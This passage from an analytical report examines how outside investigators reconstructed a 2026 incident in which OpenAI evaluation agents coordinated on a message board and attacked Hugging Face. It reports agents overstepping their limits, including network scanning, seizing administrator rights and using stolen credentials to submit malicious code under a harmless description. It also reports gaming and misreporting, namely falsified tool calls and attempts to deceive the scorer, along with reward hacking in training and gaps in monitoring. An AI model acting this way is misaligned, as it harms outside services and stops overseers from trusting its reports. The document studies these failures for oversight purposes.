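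They looked for entries where an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or receiving a dated reply from a web server. They then spaced the entries between two known times evenly. Suppose an agent saw the time 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:20 at entry 140. Each entry gets 30 seconds, so the estimate for entry 110 is 14:05. But if entry 105 started a program that ran for 15 minutes, the true time of entry 110 was about 14:16.

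To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was wrong by about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covers places where estimating is easy.

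The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions to check their estimates. The estimates were accurate to within a few seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such points. Twenty cases are too few to reveal rare large errors, and Wijk and colleagues expect that some estimates near the start or end of a transcript are wrong by hours.

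An error of a few minutes hardly matters when describing an attack that developed over three days, but it does matter when investigators want to know which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have used one technique before the agent that announced it on the board did, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out errors in their estimated times. They would not have needed to estimate the times if each entry had included an eight-byte timestamp.

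### How selection changed the findings

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities that the agents had used. For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, for the message board's address in all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the 1,196 were already in the earlier set, so the total was about 1,300.

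Records chosen for signs of an intrusion can show how the intrusion happened, but not how likely an agent was to take part. Similarly, a fleet log that keeps only the episodes with collisions can't show how likely an agent was to collide.

The search for board users also found agents that had read the board but did not join the attack. Wijk and colleagues could therefore calculate that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. The same calculation on the earlier set would have been almost meaningless, because OpenAI had picked those transcripts for signs that the agents took part.

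The earlier set also covered much less of the attack than the investigators first thought. They picked 15 messages about Hugging Face at random and could match only three to an author among their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and matched 25%, which it considered a slight underestimate.

With the larger set, the investigators found the falsified tool calls, which an earlier search had missed. They also realized that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They had previously taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects.

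OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the search for board users leaves out all those that never found the board, so nobody can use its results to work out why some agents found it and others did not. OpenAI also had data on the other agents, and reports that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to use the board.

### Estimating what is missing

To check how complete the 1,300 transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments. For each message, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that had posted it. This check was possible because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events.

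| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author's transcript and the action | 93 |
| Found the author's transcript but not the action | 6 |
| Did not find the author | 1 |

(The breakdown in their report lists seven messages in the middle group, which would make 101 in total.) In most of these cases, the transcript of the agent that wrote the message had ended too early or lost the action in a reset. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

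A sample of 100 can support only a limited claim. If a share p of all messages has no author in the set, the probability that a random sample of n messages contains none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 100, this falls to 5% when p is about 3%. Even if the investigators had found every author in the sample, they could have said with 95% confidence only that no more than about 3% were missing overall. With one author missing from the sample, the limit rises to 4.7%, so "well over 95%" is slightly more than the sample supports by itself. A sample of 300 with no misses would lower the limit to 1%. The calculation is the same for a record of 63,000 messages or 63 million.

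Three per cent of 63,000 messages is still about 1,900, and one of them could be the most important. The sample also favours agents that wrote a lot. If 100 of the 1,200 agents had posted one message each and were all missing from the set, they would account for 8% of the agents but only 0.2% of the messages, and the test would probably not detect their absence. The test also can't detect agents that read the board but never posted, or messages that agents exchanged elsewhere.

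### AI agents as readers

If the average transcript had one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read it. Reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that this used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free.

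The investigators ran 12 searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert a human. The model read each transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports on them. The investigators themselves read many board messages and the passages identified in these reports.

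The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of what several of the searches produced. They did discover a number of errors:

- While preparing a draft chart, an agent left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another agent described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
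- The search for falsified tool calls missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board.

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were systematic, in that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, but GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader check the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

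Random errors partly cancel out over many transcripts, but a consistent bias does not. If the AI readers regularly describe deception too kindly, reading ten times as many transcripts gives the same wrong impression with more confidence. This bias was harder to rule out because GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have. Having another developer's model read even a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, because it might have shared fewer of GPT-5.6 Sol's biases.

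### Checking an automated reading

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out four principles for this kind of work. The analyst should decide what question to answer from the logs, confirm that the record contains what is needed to answer it, check the AI reader's labels against human labels, and only then calculate how the labels relate to outcomes.

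Which errors matter most depends on what investigators are asking. If they are looking for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, missed cases are the main danger. People can easily check the few cases that an AI reader reports, so the search should be broad and accept many false alarms. If they are estimating how common a behaviour is, missed cases make the estimate too low and false alarms make it too high, so both need measuring.

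The comparison with human readers should use transcripts that the analyst did not use to write the instructions, since instructions tuned to particular examples will do well on them. It should also include transcripts in which the AI reader found nothing. The search for falsified tool calls flagged 96 transcripts and left about 1,200 unflagged. Suppose that all 96 were correct, and that people read 100 of the unflagged transcripts at random and found two more cases. This would suggest about 24 missed cases in total, so the AI reader would have found 96 out of 120, or 80%. But two cases in 100 are also consistent with up to about 6% of the unflagged transcripts being missed cases, which would mean the AI reader found only 56%. These checks are laborious when a transcript has millions of tokens, though people could check randomly chosen sections.

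Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that a claim based on agent logs needs supporting evidence, a standard to judge it by and a way of validating it. By this measure, Wijk and colleagues have strong evidence for the number of board messages and the completeness of the transcripts. Their evidence that agents rarely tried to hide from people is weaker, because it depends mostly on what GPT-5.6 Sol identified as hiding. They say their searches could have missed stronger examples.

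A link between a label and an outcome also does not establish a cause. Agents with impossible tasks were much more common on the board, but they may also have worked longer before giving up, and either the impossible task or the extra time could have led them there. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment. The outside investigators could not run one because the research model had been deactivated.

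Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader, because recognising one specified behaviour in a limited piece of text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They are answering the objection that AI readers bring back the problem they were meant to solve, since someone must then evaluate the readers. The Hugging Face investigation supports their argument only in part. The AI readers traced 93 of 100 messages to a precise action, a narrow task whose answers people can check. They did worse when the evidence was spread over a long transcript or when they had to judge what an agent was trying to do.

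Kirgis and colleagues also show how much careful reading can change a result. They examined a test in which agents act as airline customer-service staff, starting with tasks solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. AI readers looked for faults in the test, and people checked each case. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguous instructions. Without these tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Starting with rarely solved tasks would also have picked out the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved, before their effect on the agents became a security problem.

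### OpenAI's account of its monitoring

OpenAI's report shows that the company had evidence of the agents' behaviour well before the attack. Agents had been leaving one another messages in Artifactory since May, and an internal team noticed this around 26 May. Later alerts led to the following responses.

| Date | What OpenAI found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents were scanning the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
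| 5 July | Agents had overloaded Artifactory and gained administrator rights over it | OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity in Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

In June and early July, the logging worked and people looked at the results, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realise how significant the communication was. A more complete record would not have fixed this, because an on-call engineer who treats each event as a fault in one server has little reason to ask what a thousand agents are doing together.

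OpenAI also had a program for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it had focused on internal coding agents rather than research workloads such as these evaluations. The company now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A new protocol will define who may stop a run and which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

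OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI built and tested the monitor knowing what had happened, and a test on one known incident doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a different one or how many false alarms it would raise. The outside investigators did not examine the claim, because OpenAI's remedies were outside their scope.

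For reinforcement learning, the most important evidence came from training records that only OpenAI could search. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings during part of its training, and that this behaviour had sometimes earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library. It found a way into the environment where the library was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. The rewards had therefore encouraged some of the behaviour that later appeared in the attack, which investigators could not have learned from the July transcripts alone.

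The two reports disagree on some points. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think that most were trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping the solutions off the internet would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer. OpenAI also says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the outside investigators found falsified calls in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains this. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to resolve such differences.

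### The terms of access

A month before the two reports appeared, METR described what a full investigation of such an incident would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal for an investigation lasting weeks or months. The table compares the proposal with the access METR and Redwood Research received.

| METR's proposal | Access in this investigation |
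|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with some activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None; training was outside the scope |

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits.

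Critics have argued that the team was too small and its questions too narrow, and that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation can edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. Wijk and colleagues accept part of this. They write that they knew they needed to keep good relations with AI companies, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they note it in the report.

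The investigators also describe OpenAI as forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied more data. It did not have to do this, and the data greatly improved the report. However, the investigators had asked for a broader set of transcripts on 3 August, and OpenAI initially chose to continue with the existing set because a complete one would take much longer to assemble. If they had published after their second visit, their account would have relied on transcripts covering less than a third of the attack and would have missed the falsified tool calls.
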